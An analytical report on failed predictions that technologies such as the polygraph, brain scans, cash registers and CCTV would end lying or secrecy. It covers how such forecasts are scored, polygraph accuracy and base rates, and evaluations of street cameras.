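# Why predictions that technology would end deception or secrecy failed

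## The predictions and how to judge them

For more than a century, inventors, politicians, executives and novelists have predicted that one new technology or another, at least five in all, would make lying or secrecy impossible, or nearly so. The polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily signs such as blood pressure and breathing while a person answers questions. The psychologist William Marston called his early blood-pressure test the end of a "long, futile striving" to tell truth from deception, according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*. The boldest prediction about cameras comes from a novel, Dave Eggers's *The Circle* (2013), in which a company spreads cheap networked cameras around the world and its most fanatical employee preaches that "secrets are lies". Hables Gray (2016) takes the idea seriously in *Could Technology End Secrecy?*. Singapore's senior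 minister Lee Kuan Yew told the prime minister of Vietnam that in an age of computers and instant communications, "if you try to hide, you are in trouble" (quoted in Florini 1998, *The End of Secrecy*). Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, believed that sharing information online would make "all of us" more honest, according to an interview with the author David Kirkpatrick on Michigan Public (2010). Blockchains are ledgers that many computers hold in matching copies, so that no single party can quietly alter an entry. Richard Ainsworth and Andrew Shact titled a paper on them "Blockchain (Distributed Ledger Technology) Solves VAT Fraud", which Sales Data Controller lists beside other work on tax evasion.

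These claims differ in strength and subject. Zuckerberg expected more honesty, not an end to lying, and Ainsworth and Shact were writing about a single tax. Some of the claims are about lies and others are about hidden facts.

### Deception and secrecy

Deception means causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Secrecy means deliberately keeping information from people who would want it. A bar owner who doesn't publish the night's takings is keeping a secret but deceiving nobody, while one who lies about them on a tax return is doing both. An eyewitness who sincerely misremembers a robbery is wrong but not lying, so even a flawless lie detector would not flag the testimony.

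A device may help against deception but not secrecy, or the reverse. A lie detector is meant to detect a gap between what people say and what they believe, so it reveals nothing about a matter the questioner doesn't think to raise. A camera or a leaked file exposes a fact regardless of what anyone believes about it, but it is poor at catching lies about motive. As Florini puts it, transparency "reveals behavior, but not intent".

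"Brain fingerprinting", described in Reason's *A Truth Machine* (2001), shows how easily people confuse the two. The psychiatrist Lawrence Farwell flashed words and pictures on a screen, including details of a crime that only the culprit and the investigators would know. He used a headband of sensors to look for an electrical response that he took as a sign of recognition. "It's not actually a lie detector," Farwell said. It tests whether a person remembers certain information, which they may have an innocent reason for knowing. Farwell reported perfect accuracy, including a test in which he identified the 17 FBI agents in a group of 21 people. J. Peter Rosenfeld, a Northwestern University psychologist who ran similar studies, got about 80 percent and did not believe Farwell's figure.

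In this report, transparency means that outsiders can find out what a person or organisation is doing. Florini uses the word more narrowly, for deliberate disclosure, so a government whose files leak has not become transparent in that sense. Verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting the person who makes it. For example, an inspector can verify a bar's tax return by comparing it with a tamper-proof record of sales, but not by phoning the owner to ask whether the return is correct.

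### Who makes the forecasts

Some of the forecasts are sales pitches, including Farwell's perfect score and much of what Marston said. The people behind them gain if others believe them now, whatever happens later. Other forecasts are political arguments. Lee was urging a neighbour to open up its financial system, and President Bill Clinton was trying to win support for a policy in his 2000 speech on the internet and China. Scholars usually hedge their forecasts more, but Rosenfeld, a scholar, hedged very little when *Reason* asked whether brain research would lead to accurate lie detection: "Absolutely. Within 10 years, maybe even five."

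In James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine* (1996), scientists invent an infallible lie detector in 2024. Yong (2012) writes in *Will we ever have a fool-proof lie detector?* that the device abolishes crime and "generally saves humanity from self-destruction". The date should not count against Halperin, who told *Reason* that a neuroscientist friend had guessed 50 years, if ever, and that he chose 2024 so that the idea "wouldn't seem too ridiculous". Fiction matters less for its dates than for its picture of a world where the truth is simply available. Halperin gives that world both benefits and problems, while Eggers makes it menacing.

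Newspapers turn one kind of claim into another and often drop the caveats. In 1911 two men at a New Jersey training school, Edward Johnston and Henry Goddard, were working on a "psychometer", which measured the body's resistance to an electric current as a gauge of emotion. In the New York Times headline, which Sunday Magazine's *Electric Machine To Tell Guilt Of Criminals* (1911) reproduces, the machine might eliminate juries if someone perfected it. *The Psychometer*, an editorial on the same device, noted that its makers did not expect to finish it for a long time, but still predicted a machine no more likely to err than an adding machine, which would end most vice and crime, expose false priests and "make editors tell the truth".

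### Scoring a forecast

Most of these statements are hard to mark right or wrong. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives several reasons why old forecasts of ten years or more teach us little about how accurate such forecasts are. Many are too vague. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather predictions doesn't define reliable. Forecasters also seldom give a probability, which we need to judge their record, since someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90. And there is rarely a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether the forecast was hard to make. Predictions about the end of lying usually have all these faults. Forecasters say people will be "more honest"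 without giving a date, a measure of honesty or a probability.

Muehlhauser points out that a vague forecast can still be judged if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same verdict. As Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* explains, Arb Research scored the predictions of three science fiction writers by giving two points to those that were unambiguously right, one to those that were ambiguous or near misses, and none to those that were unambiguously wrong. Applying this scale takes judgement, though. When Spicer had an AI model score ten of the same predictions, it matched Arb's score on seven.

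A version adapted to claims about lying and secrecy needs three grades.

- A forecast has failed if its date has passed and what it predicted has not happened on any reasonable reading. Where it names no date, ten years of wide use stand in for one. The figure is arbitrary, but it is long enough for people to learn how to get round a device.
- A forecast is partly right if the technology measurably reduced the deception or secrecy in question but left much of it in place, or worked only in a narrower field than the forecaster had in mind.
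- A forecast is still open if its date lies ahead, or if it names no date and nobody has yet built the device it depends on.

Rosenfeld's forecast is one of the few with a deadline, and it failed. The ten years ended in late 2011, and in April 2012 Yong wrote that current technology still offered no prospect of a perfect detector. The guess by Halperin's friend remains open into the 2040s. The 1911 headline remains open indefinitely because it applies only to an infallible machine. While the machine is fallible, no evidence can count against the headline, and for the same reason it gives no one grounds to expect anything.

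### Two scholarly versions

Florini and Hables Gray both took on the general claim, 18 years apart, and their titles are misleading guides to what they expected.

Florini, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that secrets "will remain plentiful" because technology can hide information as well as reveal it, and gave encryption and photo editing as examples. Florini saw a change in norms that technology had made easier but had not caused. In the 1920s the victors of the First World War, except France, had little desire for intrusive weapons inspections in Germany, but in the 1990s few governments doubted that inspectors had a right to enter Iraq. Florini attributed the change to the spread of democracy and cross-border trade, and expected growing use of "regulation by revelation", in which governments make companies and states disclose what they do and rely on public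 pressure to influence their behavior.

The best evidence in the article is the Toxics Release Inventory, a register to which American companies have had to report chemical emissions under a 1986 law. Although the law set no limits, emissions of the listed chemicals from the facilities it covered fell 44 percent between 1988 and 1994, while production of those chemicals rose 18 percent. The companies supplied the numbers, so part of the fall may be a change in reporting, but emissions probably did fall. Florini cautioned that disclosure works only where a public is ready to act on it, and that a permanent global shift was "far from assured". One of the article's examples of resistance is a debate on openness that the European Union's Council of Ministers held behind closed doors in March 1998.

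By the rule above, Florini was partly right, though the doubts have proved more accurate than the hopes. Freedom of information laws spread to dozens of countries, and the Open Government Partnership had nearly 80 member governments at its peak, according to Global Brief's 2022 essay *The Decline of Transparency*. The essay also argues that in many countries the daily workings of government are less visible than they were a generation ago, but it offers examples and no measurements. One example is still telling, because Florini had praised Tony Blair's government for proposing a freedom of information act, and Blair later wrote in his memoirs that introducing it had been foolish.

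Hables Gray gave a blunter answer in the journal *Secrecy and Society*: "So can technology end secrecy? Yes." The essay begins with what digital networks had already exposed. Governments' huge stores of secrets had made huge leaks possible, and citizens had begun to watch the police with cameras, which the engineer Steve Mann calls sousveillance, or watching from below. Hables Gray then wrote that private thoughts will stay secret "not for long" because of optogenetics, a technique in which researchers insert genes from light-sensitive organisms into nerve cells so that light can switch the cells on and off. According to Hables Gray, researchers could already use it to implant memories in rats and monkeys and to read specific thoughts.

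The essay's evidence is much too weak for its conclusion. The experiments it describes used animals with genetically altered brains, which is a long way from reading an unwilling person's mind. It also states that courts already accept lie detection by brain imaging, but names no case. The forecast also weakens during the essay, from "not for long" to thoughts that "may someday" be no more private than email. With no date, no probability and no device that can read minds this way, it is still unresolved.

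### Five conditions, and a till

Grading a forecast does not explain why a device fell short. The checklist below can help by listing five conditions that would have to hold for any device to end a given kind of deception. It is this report's own, and the conditions could be divided differently.

The cash register is a good test case. James Ritty, an American bar owner, invented it in 1879 to stop employees pocketing money, and named the first model "Ritty's Incorruptible Cashier" (Science Museum, *National Cash Register co model 422X cash register*). Other merchants wanted such a machine too. Kidwell (2014) explains in *Mathematical Treasure* that they were increasingly hiring strangers, and that the machine Ritty and his brother built had keys for each amount and a mechanism that kept the total.

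1. The device captures a signal. A till records a sale only when someone presses the keys, so a barman who takes the cash and rings up nothing leaves no trace in it.
2. The signal tracks the truth. In the "Wagon Wheel" scam, which Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, describe, a waiter takes payment for a drink, moves it in the system to a new table that has ordered the same thing, reprints the first bill without it and keeps the difference. The till now holds a complete record with a wrong total.
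3. The record reaches someone independent of the deceiver. A till can protect an owner from the staff, but it does little to protect the tax office from the owner, who controls the records. The intergovernmental OECD's *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017) describes "zappers", devices or programs that owners connect to a till to delete past sales or shrink them.
4. That person reads the record rightly and acts. Most of the restaurant managers whom Pierce and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to dismiss staff whom a monitoring system had flagged, since training replacements is expensive and accusations breed resentment.
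5. Deceivers cannot cheaply change method. As tills went electronic, owners who had once pocketed cash took up zappers, and then online services, often abroad, that alter the sales data remotely or crash the hard drive.

The Incorruptible Cashier did not live up to its name. 130 years later NCR, the company that grew out of Ritty's patents, was selling restaurants software to catch staff who cheated its tills. Pierce and colleagues followed 392 restaurants that received the software on dates set by the installers' schedule, not by how much theft they had. Identifiable theft fell 22 percent, or about $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose about 7 percent, or $2,975 a week. Some of the extra revenue may be hidden theft that stopped, since the software reports only flagrant cases to avoid accusing innocent people. Pierce and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that waiters who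 could no longer steal worked harder for sales and tips.

Tax authorities have done better by changing who controls the record. They require recorders that lock in each sale as it happens, and in some countries the recorder sends the data straight to the tax office. The OECD reports that revenue from value added tax in Hungary rose 15 percent in the affected sectors after the first year, and that tax collected on sales in Rwanda was up 20 percent two years after the new registers came in. These are before-and-after figures from the authorities themselves, and economic growth may account for some of the rise. In Quebec, the time needed to audit a restaurant fell from 70 hours to three, and inspections rose from 120 a year to 8,000. The recorders still can't capture sales that nobody rings up.

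### The cases that get remembered

People remember the polygraph and the promise of an honest internet because the claims were grand and the disappointment was public. Few people think of the cash register as a prediction about deception. A list of famous failures is therefore not a random sample of such forecasts, and nobody can work out a failure rate from it. Muehlhauser similarly notes that in the wider argument over long-range forecasting, people who think it works list the hits and people who think it is hopeless list the misses.

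One remedy for biased samples is to choose the forecasters before checking their accuracy. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports on a study that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb on that principle. The study covered Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their stories rather than their accuracy, and used only predictions from their nonfiction. Asimov got about half of his predictions right, and Heinlein about 35 percent. Luu, in *Futurist Predictions*, gave a different set of futurists much lower scores, including 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku, and blamed "panacea thinking", the belief that one favoured technology will solve everything. The difference between the two results shows how much they depend on which futurists are sampled.

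No one has drawn such a sample for predictions about lying and secrecy. The well-known cases can still show how devices fall short, which is the purpose of the five conditions. Satellites in arms control belong among these cases because the forecast about them partly came true. Predictions that lying would become impossible were almost certain to fail, however useful the device, because a single successful lie refutes them. Their failure therefore deserves little weight, and a better test is how much deception the device removed and for how long.

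## The polygraph

William Marston began work on his deception test in 1915, as a graduate student in a Harvard psychology laboratory. His son later credited the idea to Marston's wife, Elizabeth, who had noticed that her blood pressure seemed to climb when she "got mad or excited". The story comes from a historical appendix to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review requested by the US Department of Energy. Inferring lies from signs of emotions such as anger and excitement has been the weak point of lie detection ever since.

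### Marston's claims and Larson's doubts

Marston asked questions while taking the subject's blood pressure five times a minute with a cuff and stethoscope, then drew a curve through the readings. In October 1917, with the United States at war, he offered the method to a committee of the same National Research Council as a possible way to detect spies, and wired its chairman about "remarkable results" from thirty tests. He also published his findings that year, and he asserted that blood pressure gave a "practically infallible test of the consciousness of an attitude of deception". He later called the lie detector a psychological medicine that would "cure crime itself when properly administered" (Invention & Technology quotes both claims). He eventually claimed 97 correct verdicts in 100 criminal cases in Boston, without any independent check on who had been lying.

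In December 1917 the psychologist John Shepard, one of the first people to review Marston's method, told the committee that anything demanding as much mental or emotional effort as lying would produce the same bodily changes, so nobody could reliably judge an individual case. The committee voted to pursue the work anyway, though it never hired Marston or paid for his research.

John Larson, a police psychologist in Berkeley, California, built the prototype of the modern polygraph in 1921. His machine recorded pulse, blood pressure and breathing continuously in ink on paper, whereas Marston had taken separate readings. In an early trial, Larson used it to look for a shoplifter among 38 women in a university dormitory. The test implicated one of them, who later confessed.

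Larson published in scientific journals, publicly doubted that courts should accept polygraph results, and finally lost faith in the technique. He decided that it worked mainly by intimidating people, and that in many places it was "nothing more than a psychological third degree". (The third degree is police slang for getting a confession by bullying or force.) His former assistant Leonarde Keeler patented a portable version, controlled who could buy it and sold it to police forces and businesses, though even he admitted that there was no such thing as a lie detector. Keeler's machine became the standard one.

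### What the machine records

The basic design has hardly changed since the 1930s. An examiner attaches three kinds of sensor.

1. A cuff on the upper arm picks up each pulse and the slower rise and fall of blood pressure.
2. A corrugated tube across the chest stretches with each breath. Many machines have a second one, so that they can track the chest and abdomen separately.
3. Two electrodes on the fingers pass a tiny current through the hand. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, so a drop in resistance is a sign of arousal.

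Electronic sensors and software have replaced the bellows and pens, and some programs now score the charts. All three measurements reflect the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the body's involuntary functions.

The polygraph does measure these things, but whether the measurements reveal lying is disputed. The usual theory is that liars fear being caught and that this fear causes bodily changes. Both steps can fail. A practised liar may feel little fear, and an honest person may feel a great deal, or may be angry at an insulting question, embarrassed, or reminded of something else. The National Research Council concluded that the responses are not uniquely related to deception and that the theory behind the test is "quite weak". It also cited evidence that truthful people may react as examiners expect liars to if others already believe them guilty or if they belong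 to a stigmatised group. Because the bodily responses themselves are ambiguous, whatever the equipment, the Council expected further work on technique to bring only modest gains.

### Control questions

An examiner cannot interpret a single reaction without a baseline, because people differ in how easily they sweat and how fast their hearts beat. Larson therefore mixed questions about the crime, which examiners call relevant questions, with harmless ones, such as whether the subject's name was Jane. This is a poor comparison, because most people would react more to an accusation than to a question about their name.

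In the 1950s a lawyer, John Reid, developed the control question, which examiners now usually call the comparison question. It works roughly like this.

1. The examiner goes over the questions with the subject beforehand.
2. Among them is a broad one about past misconduct, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?". The examiner assumes that almost everyone has, and that almost everyone will deny it.
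3. The examiner compares the reaction to that probable lie with the reaction to the relevant question, for example "Did you take the money from the safe on Friday?".
4. A stronger reaction to the relevant question counts as a sign of deception. A stronger reaction to the control question counts as a sign of truth, and if the two are about equal the result is inconclusive.

The method assumes that an innocent person will worry more about an old, petty theft than about the crime under investigation. But innocent suspects know which question could send them to prison. Reid tried to allow for this by adding "guilt complex" questions about a made-up crime. The subject's denial had to be true, so the questions were meant to show how strongly that person reacted to any accusation.

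Reid also wanted examiners to consider tone of voice, gestures and the facts of the case. Examiners in the room tend to be more accurate than experts who see only the charts afterwards, so some of the polygraph's accuracy probably comes from the examiner. The Council found essentially no evidence on how much the machine adds.

The psychologist David Lykken, a leading critic, developed a test with better logic. In his "guilty knowledge test", the examiner lists several versions of a detail from the crime, such as the colour of the victim's sweater, and looks for a reaction to the correct one. An innocent person can't know which one that is. Farwell's "brain fingerprinting" uses the same idea with a different sensor. The method only works when investigators know something that the public doesn't, and an agency that screens thousands of employees for unknown spies has no such details to ask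 about.

### How accurate is it?

Polygraph specialists usually put the test's accuracy at 90 to 95 percent. The National Research Council based its estimate on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes, in which a volunteer "steals" something and then denies it. It found that in tests about specific incidents, with subjects untrained in beating the test, polygraphs could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Real accuracy is almost certainly lower. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, and in field studies researchers often can't establish who was lying, or the examiner already knew the evidence.

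By the rule set out earlier, Marston's forecast has failed. The polygraph has been widely used for a century, far longer than ten years, and no reasonable reading of "practically infallible" fits these results. The machine does modestly better than guessing in some circumstances, though, and people went on to use it for a much harder job.

In screening, examiners ask employees or applicants about misconduct in general, typically with questions such as whether they have ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. Two people who once said slightly too much to a spouse may understand that question differently and react differently. The Council found no clear, stable agreement in any agency on what counts as a truthful answer, so accuracy in screening is almost certainly worse than in criminal cases.

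### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Accusations in 1999 of Chinese espionage at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory prompted the Council's study. The Department of Energy had responded to them by scheduling polygraph tests for hundreds of its scientists, who protested loudly. To show what such a programme could achieve, the Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

The Council assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. It thought no real polygraph could be that accurate. Examiners must still choose the score at which someone fails, and the Council worked through two possible thresholds.

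| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict setting catches eight of the ten spies, but 1,598 innocent people also fail. Only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Its three inputs here are the base rate of spies (10 in 10,000, or 0.001), the chance that a spy fails (0.8), and the chance that an innocent person fails (1,598 in 9,990, or 0.16).

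P(spy given a failure) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) = 0.0008 / 0.1606 ≈ 0.005

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent person (0.8 against 0.16), so a failure raises the odds to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. Spies are so rare among the employees that a person who fails is still almost certainly innocent. For even half of the failures to be spies, the test would have to fail only eight innocent people instead of 1,598.

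In a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, failing the same test at the same setting raises the odds of guilt from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. A detective may therefore have good reason to find the polygraph useful, while a security officer using the same machine gets mostly false alarms. The National Research Council found that, across the plausible range, the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy.

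The lenient setting cuts the false alarms to 39, but eight of the ten spies now pass. It also classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, though a machine that passed everybody would score 99.9 percent. An agency can therefore truthfully quote a very high accuracy figure for a test that misses most of the spies.

In practice, agencies seem to prefer leniency. The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported that a very small proportion of people failed, which is possible only if the test misses most deceivers. The Council's figures also assume that nobody tries to beat the test, and it found reason for concern that people may be able to learn how. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

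Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Russians, passed polygraph examinations while he was spying. We can't estimate the test's error rate from one case. But besides failing to catch a spy, a passed test may lead his colleagues to trust him more.

### The marked deck

Keeler liked to begin an examination with a card trick. The subject picked a playing card from a marked deck, looked at it and answered "no" to every question about it, such as whether it was red or a face card. Keeler said after each answer whether it was true, and finally named the card. He wanted to convince the subject that the machine could not be fooled, so that a guilty person would be more afraid and react more strongly to the real questions.

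So the polygraph involves deception from the start, which explains a lot about its history. The test may have utility (useful effects) without much validity (results that track the truth). Its most important useful effect is confession. Before the test, examiners invite subjects to clear up anything that might disturb the results, and afterward they invite them to explain any suspicious reactions. Some subjects admit to minor misdeeds or serious crimes. Larson's shoplifter confessed, and there is a fair amount of anecdotal evidence that many others have too.

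None of this requires a working machine. Psychologists use the term "bogus pipeline" for an inert device that subjects believe to be a lie detector. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a bogus one. Hardly anyone has compared the two, so they may not work equally well, but the sensors have not been shown to help produce confessions. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported in 1983 that the National Security Agency appeared to use the polygraph to encourage admissions rather than to determine the truth as such. McCuin (2017), who supported testing White House staff for leaks, reported a remark by a friend in the intelligence community that the machine is often "little more than a prop".

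If the device works partly because people believe in it, its users have a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. An examiner who told subjects that one innocent person in six would fail might get fewer confessions, and an agency that published its own version of the Council's table might deter fewer spies. The Council made a similar point about lenient settings, which deter people only as long as it isn't widely known that almost nobody fails. Marston's claims were false, but they helped create the public belief on which confessions and deterrence depend. By 1938 he was appearing in advertisements for Gillette razor blades, which assured readers that "the Lie Detector tells all".

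But officials hear the same claims. Since they are tested too, they have to believe in the polygraph for it to work on them, yet they have to doubt it to use the results sensibly. The Council worried most about officials, because one who trusts the test too much may relax other precautions, such as regular reinvestigation of staff, or end the career of someone who did nothing wrong.

### Courts and employers

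The courts were sceptical early on. James Frye confessed to murdering a Washington physician, then withdrew the confession. Marston tested him in jail and found his denial truthful, but the trial judge kept the evidence from the jury, which convicted Frye. In 1923 an appeals court upheld the judge, ruling that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance" in its field before experts can testify about it. This was the dominant American standard for scientific evidence of all kinds until 1993, when the Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion. But in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998) the Court still stressed that there is "simply no way to know" whether a polygraph examiner is right in a particular case.

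States could set their own rules, and by the early 2000s, 35 of them admitted polygraph results if both sides agreed beforehand. Prosecutors offered such an agreement to Floyd Fay, whom Ohio police had arrested for murder in 1978 with little hard evidence. He could try to clear himself with a polygraph if they could use the result in court. Fay knew he was innocent and accepted. He failed, the court convicted him, and he served three years of a life sentence before investigators found the real killers. The polygraph performs best in cases like his, with a specific crime and a named suspect. But even on the Council's generous figures, about one in six of the suspects who fail at the strict setting is innocent.

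Private employers also used the polygraph widely. One Dallas firm tested 42,000 job applicants in 1964, and examiners asked about drug use, undisclosed pregnancies and political opinions. By the 1970s screening had overtaken criminal investigation as the polygraph's main use. Massachusetts banned compulsory tests for employment in 1959, and in 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from requiring them. The act exempted security firms and government agencies. It therefore ended most testing for fairly common offences such as theft from the till, but agencies could still use the polygraph to look for spies, who are extremely rare.

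### Brain scans

If sweat and blood pressure are too indirect as signs of lying, the obvious alternative is to measure brain activity. In 2003 the Council thought that methods based on brain activity were promising in theory but at a very early stage, and that nobody knew whether they would ever detect deception in real time. Within a few years, two American firms, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were still selling lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to which parts of the brain are more active. In the experiments this was based on, volunteers lied on instruction about a card or a mock theft, and researchers looked for regions that were more active during the lies than during truthful answers.

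The brain regions that tend to be active during lies, many of them at the front of the brain, are also active during other kinds of mental effort, so Shepard's 1917 objection applies almost word for word. A volunteer who lies at an experimenter's request is also in a very different position from a defendant.

The main American test came in *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee accused of defrauding government health insurance programmes, hired Cephos to show that he had not meant to cheat. The firm's chief executive, Steven Laken, scanned him on two sets of questions. One scan indicated that he was truthful and the other that he was deceptive. Laken attributed the deceptive result to fatigue and ran a third scan, which indicated truthfulness. He conceded that he could not say whether Semrau had told the truth on any particular question, only overall. The trial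 court excluded the evidence in 2010, partly because no one knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2012. Four years later, Hables Gray stated that courts already accepted lie detection by brain imaging, which is hard to reconcile with these rulings.

### Still in use

The Council's report did not end polygraph screening. When it came out, the FBI was testing more of its own agents because one of them, Robert Hanssen, had spied for Moscow, according to CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work*. In April 2025 the bureau confirmed that it was using polygraphs to find employees who talked to the press, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were turning to them too (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). *Media Monitor* (2026) noted that the Pentagon's latest budget request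 sought $30.3 million over five years for an improved polygraph that would use AI to score the results.

In August 2026 military investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which advises the president and has 1,500 to 2,000 people. They wanted to find out who had told reporters about missile shortages during the war with Iran. Polygraphs are routine for security clearances, but testing so many people in a leak inquiry was rare, if not unprecedented (The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026)). Nobody failed the questions about leaking, according to a CBS report cited in The Express Tribune's *High-ranking US military officials subjected to polygraph tests over information leaks* (2026).

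The Council's hypothetical test can give a rough idea of how much we can learn from that result, though a question about one particular leak is closer to a criminal case than to general screening. At the strict setting, about eight of 50 innocent people would fail, and the chance that none would is well under one in a thousand. A clean result therefore suggests that the test was run at something like the lenient setting. At that setting, the chance of nobody failing is about 82 percent if the leaker isn't in the group and about 66 percent if the leaker is. These chances are so close that the result hardly helps to decide whether the leaker was in the group.

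In response to the Council's report in 2002, the criminologist Frank Horvath asked what anyone proposed to use instead of the polygraph to catch a spy, though he did not deny that the test makes errors. Practitioners argue that laboratory studies understate its accuracy because real suspects have more at stake, although the Council found neither good theory nor clear evidence for this. Vance MacLaren, writing in the journal *Polygraph*, judged that screening makes "a valuable contribution" to national security. The strongest argument for the polygraph is that it could reduce secrecy even if its charts were meaningless. The prospect of a test may deter someone thinking of selling secrets, and some people who have already done wrong will admit it during the test.

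The Council accepted that such effects were likely. But Horvath's question leaves out alternatives that don't involve detecting lies. Agencies can also investigate people's backgrounds, check them again at intervals and restrict what any one person can see. Doctors do use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow up a positive result with a better test, and the polygraph has no such follow-up. The Council recommended that agencies that kept the polygraph treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

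Whether the deterrence is worth the false accusations and false confidence depends partly on facts for which nobody has good figures. A panel of senior scientists at Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted in 1999 that testing by the Energy Department would probably make the country less secure. The agencies were best placed to find out, but the Council reported in 2003 that they did not keep their results in a form that would let anyone measure the tests' accuracy. It also found that they were inconsistent about whether success meant catching a spy or getting someone to admit to anything at all.

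## Street cameras and police body cameras

Film of a man breaking into a car is much less ambiguous than a polygraph chart, so cameras seemed a more reliable way to expose wrongdoing. Governments have twice bought them in large numbers for that purpose. In the 1990s British ministers paid for closed-circuit television (CCTV) in streets and car parks so that criminals could no longer expect to go unseen. After 2014 American officials paid for police body cameras so that people would not have to take an officer's word for what happened.

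### Britain buys CCTV

In July 1994 David Maclean, a minister at the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, told The Times that CCTV was a "friendly eye in the sky". He said it would "put criminals on the run" and the evidence would be "clear to see". *Obscured by Cameras?* (Groombridge and Murji, 1994) quoted him as an example of how far people took the cameras' success for granted. The prime minister, John Major, told a Conservative conference the same year that cameras "have proved they can work", and he had no sympathy for anyone worried about civil liberties. Groombridge's *Evaluating CCTV* compared this with the Home Office's own 1994 guide, which warned councils not to assume that CCTV would solve all their problems by itself.

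Much of the evidence that cameras worked came from the police. In one area of Airdrie, in Scotland, they reported that crime had fallen from 1,218 offences to 324. In Newcastle it fell from 13,500 to 9,000 in about two years. But over the same period the police had changed their tactics and the city had started schemes to watch its pubs and register its bouncers, so nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras. The sociologists Groombridge and Murji had tried to evaluate a London camera scheme whose stated aims were to stop car crime and robberies of Asian women at bus stops. The monitoring reports mentioned neither offence and relied on anecdotes, some of them about traffic management. Groombridge and Murji accepted that cameras had worked in enclosed places such as car parks and sheltered housing, and later studies have mostly supported their view of car parks.

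Britain paid for street cameras before it had evidence that they worked. Armitage (2002), in *To CCTV or not to CCTV?*, a briefing for the crime-reduction charity Nacro, reported that Britain had three town-centre schemes with about 100 cameras in 1990, and 167 schemes with more than 5,000 cameras in 1997. Between 1996 and 1998, more than three-quarters of the Home Office's spending on crime prevention went on CCTV, and the government then set aside another £170 million for the years to 2003. Squires (2010), in *Evaluating CCTV*, blamed the growth on keen police officers, a security industry with good publicity and a frightened public. He also thought that ministers wanted councils and businesses to work together on crime, and offered grants that local partners had to match as a way of encouraging this.

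The British figures impressed the American writer David Brin, who built a much larger forecast on them. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), he described two cities "ten or twenty years from now" where tiny cameras look down from every lamp post and street crime has nearly vanished. In the first city, only the police see the pictures. In the second, anyone can view any camera on a wristwatch, including the ones in the police control room. A woman out late can check that nobody is waiting round the corner, and an officer arresting a shoplifter knows that strangers are watching. Brin thought no law could keep the cameras out, and people could choose only who would control them.

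Brin's twenty years ended in 2018. A 2013 post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, had already objected that street crime still existed and so did street signs without cameras. Brin had relied on reports such as one from the English town of King's Lynn, where crime in and around the filmed areas had reportedly dropped to one-seventieth of its former level. Researchers later estimated that cameras reduced crime by about an eighth on average. His forecast about street crime failed, though he had called the two cities an allegory and possibly a gross oversimplification. His question about who controls the cameras has held up much better.

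### What happened to crime

The Home Office eventually paid for a careful test, Gill and Spriggs's *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (2005), which compared changes in recorded crime in 13 places that installed cameras with changes in similar places that had none. Crime fell substantially relative to the comparison area in six of the 13, but the fall was statistically significant in only two, and other changes could explain one of those two falls. The remaining significant fall was in Hawkeye, a scheme in car parks. Gill and Spriggs wrote that "successive governments" had "oversold" CCTV as the answer to crime.

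They also described how CCTV was oversold. Councils bid for cameras because grants were available and neighbouring towns already had them. Some statistics in the bids were compiled inexpertly, and others were distorted to support the case. Few applicants thought they had to show that CCTV worked, because they assumed the government would not be paying for it otherwise.

Gill and Spriggs gave two main reasons for not concluding that cameras are useless. The first was that cameras can raise recorded crime by revealing offences that nobody would have reported, which may hide a real fall in crime. This problem affects nearly every study that relies on police records. They also argued that many of the schemes were too badly run to be a good test of the technology. That may be true, but a council deciding whether to buy cameras needs to know how they perform when councils run them.

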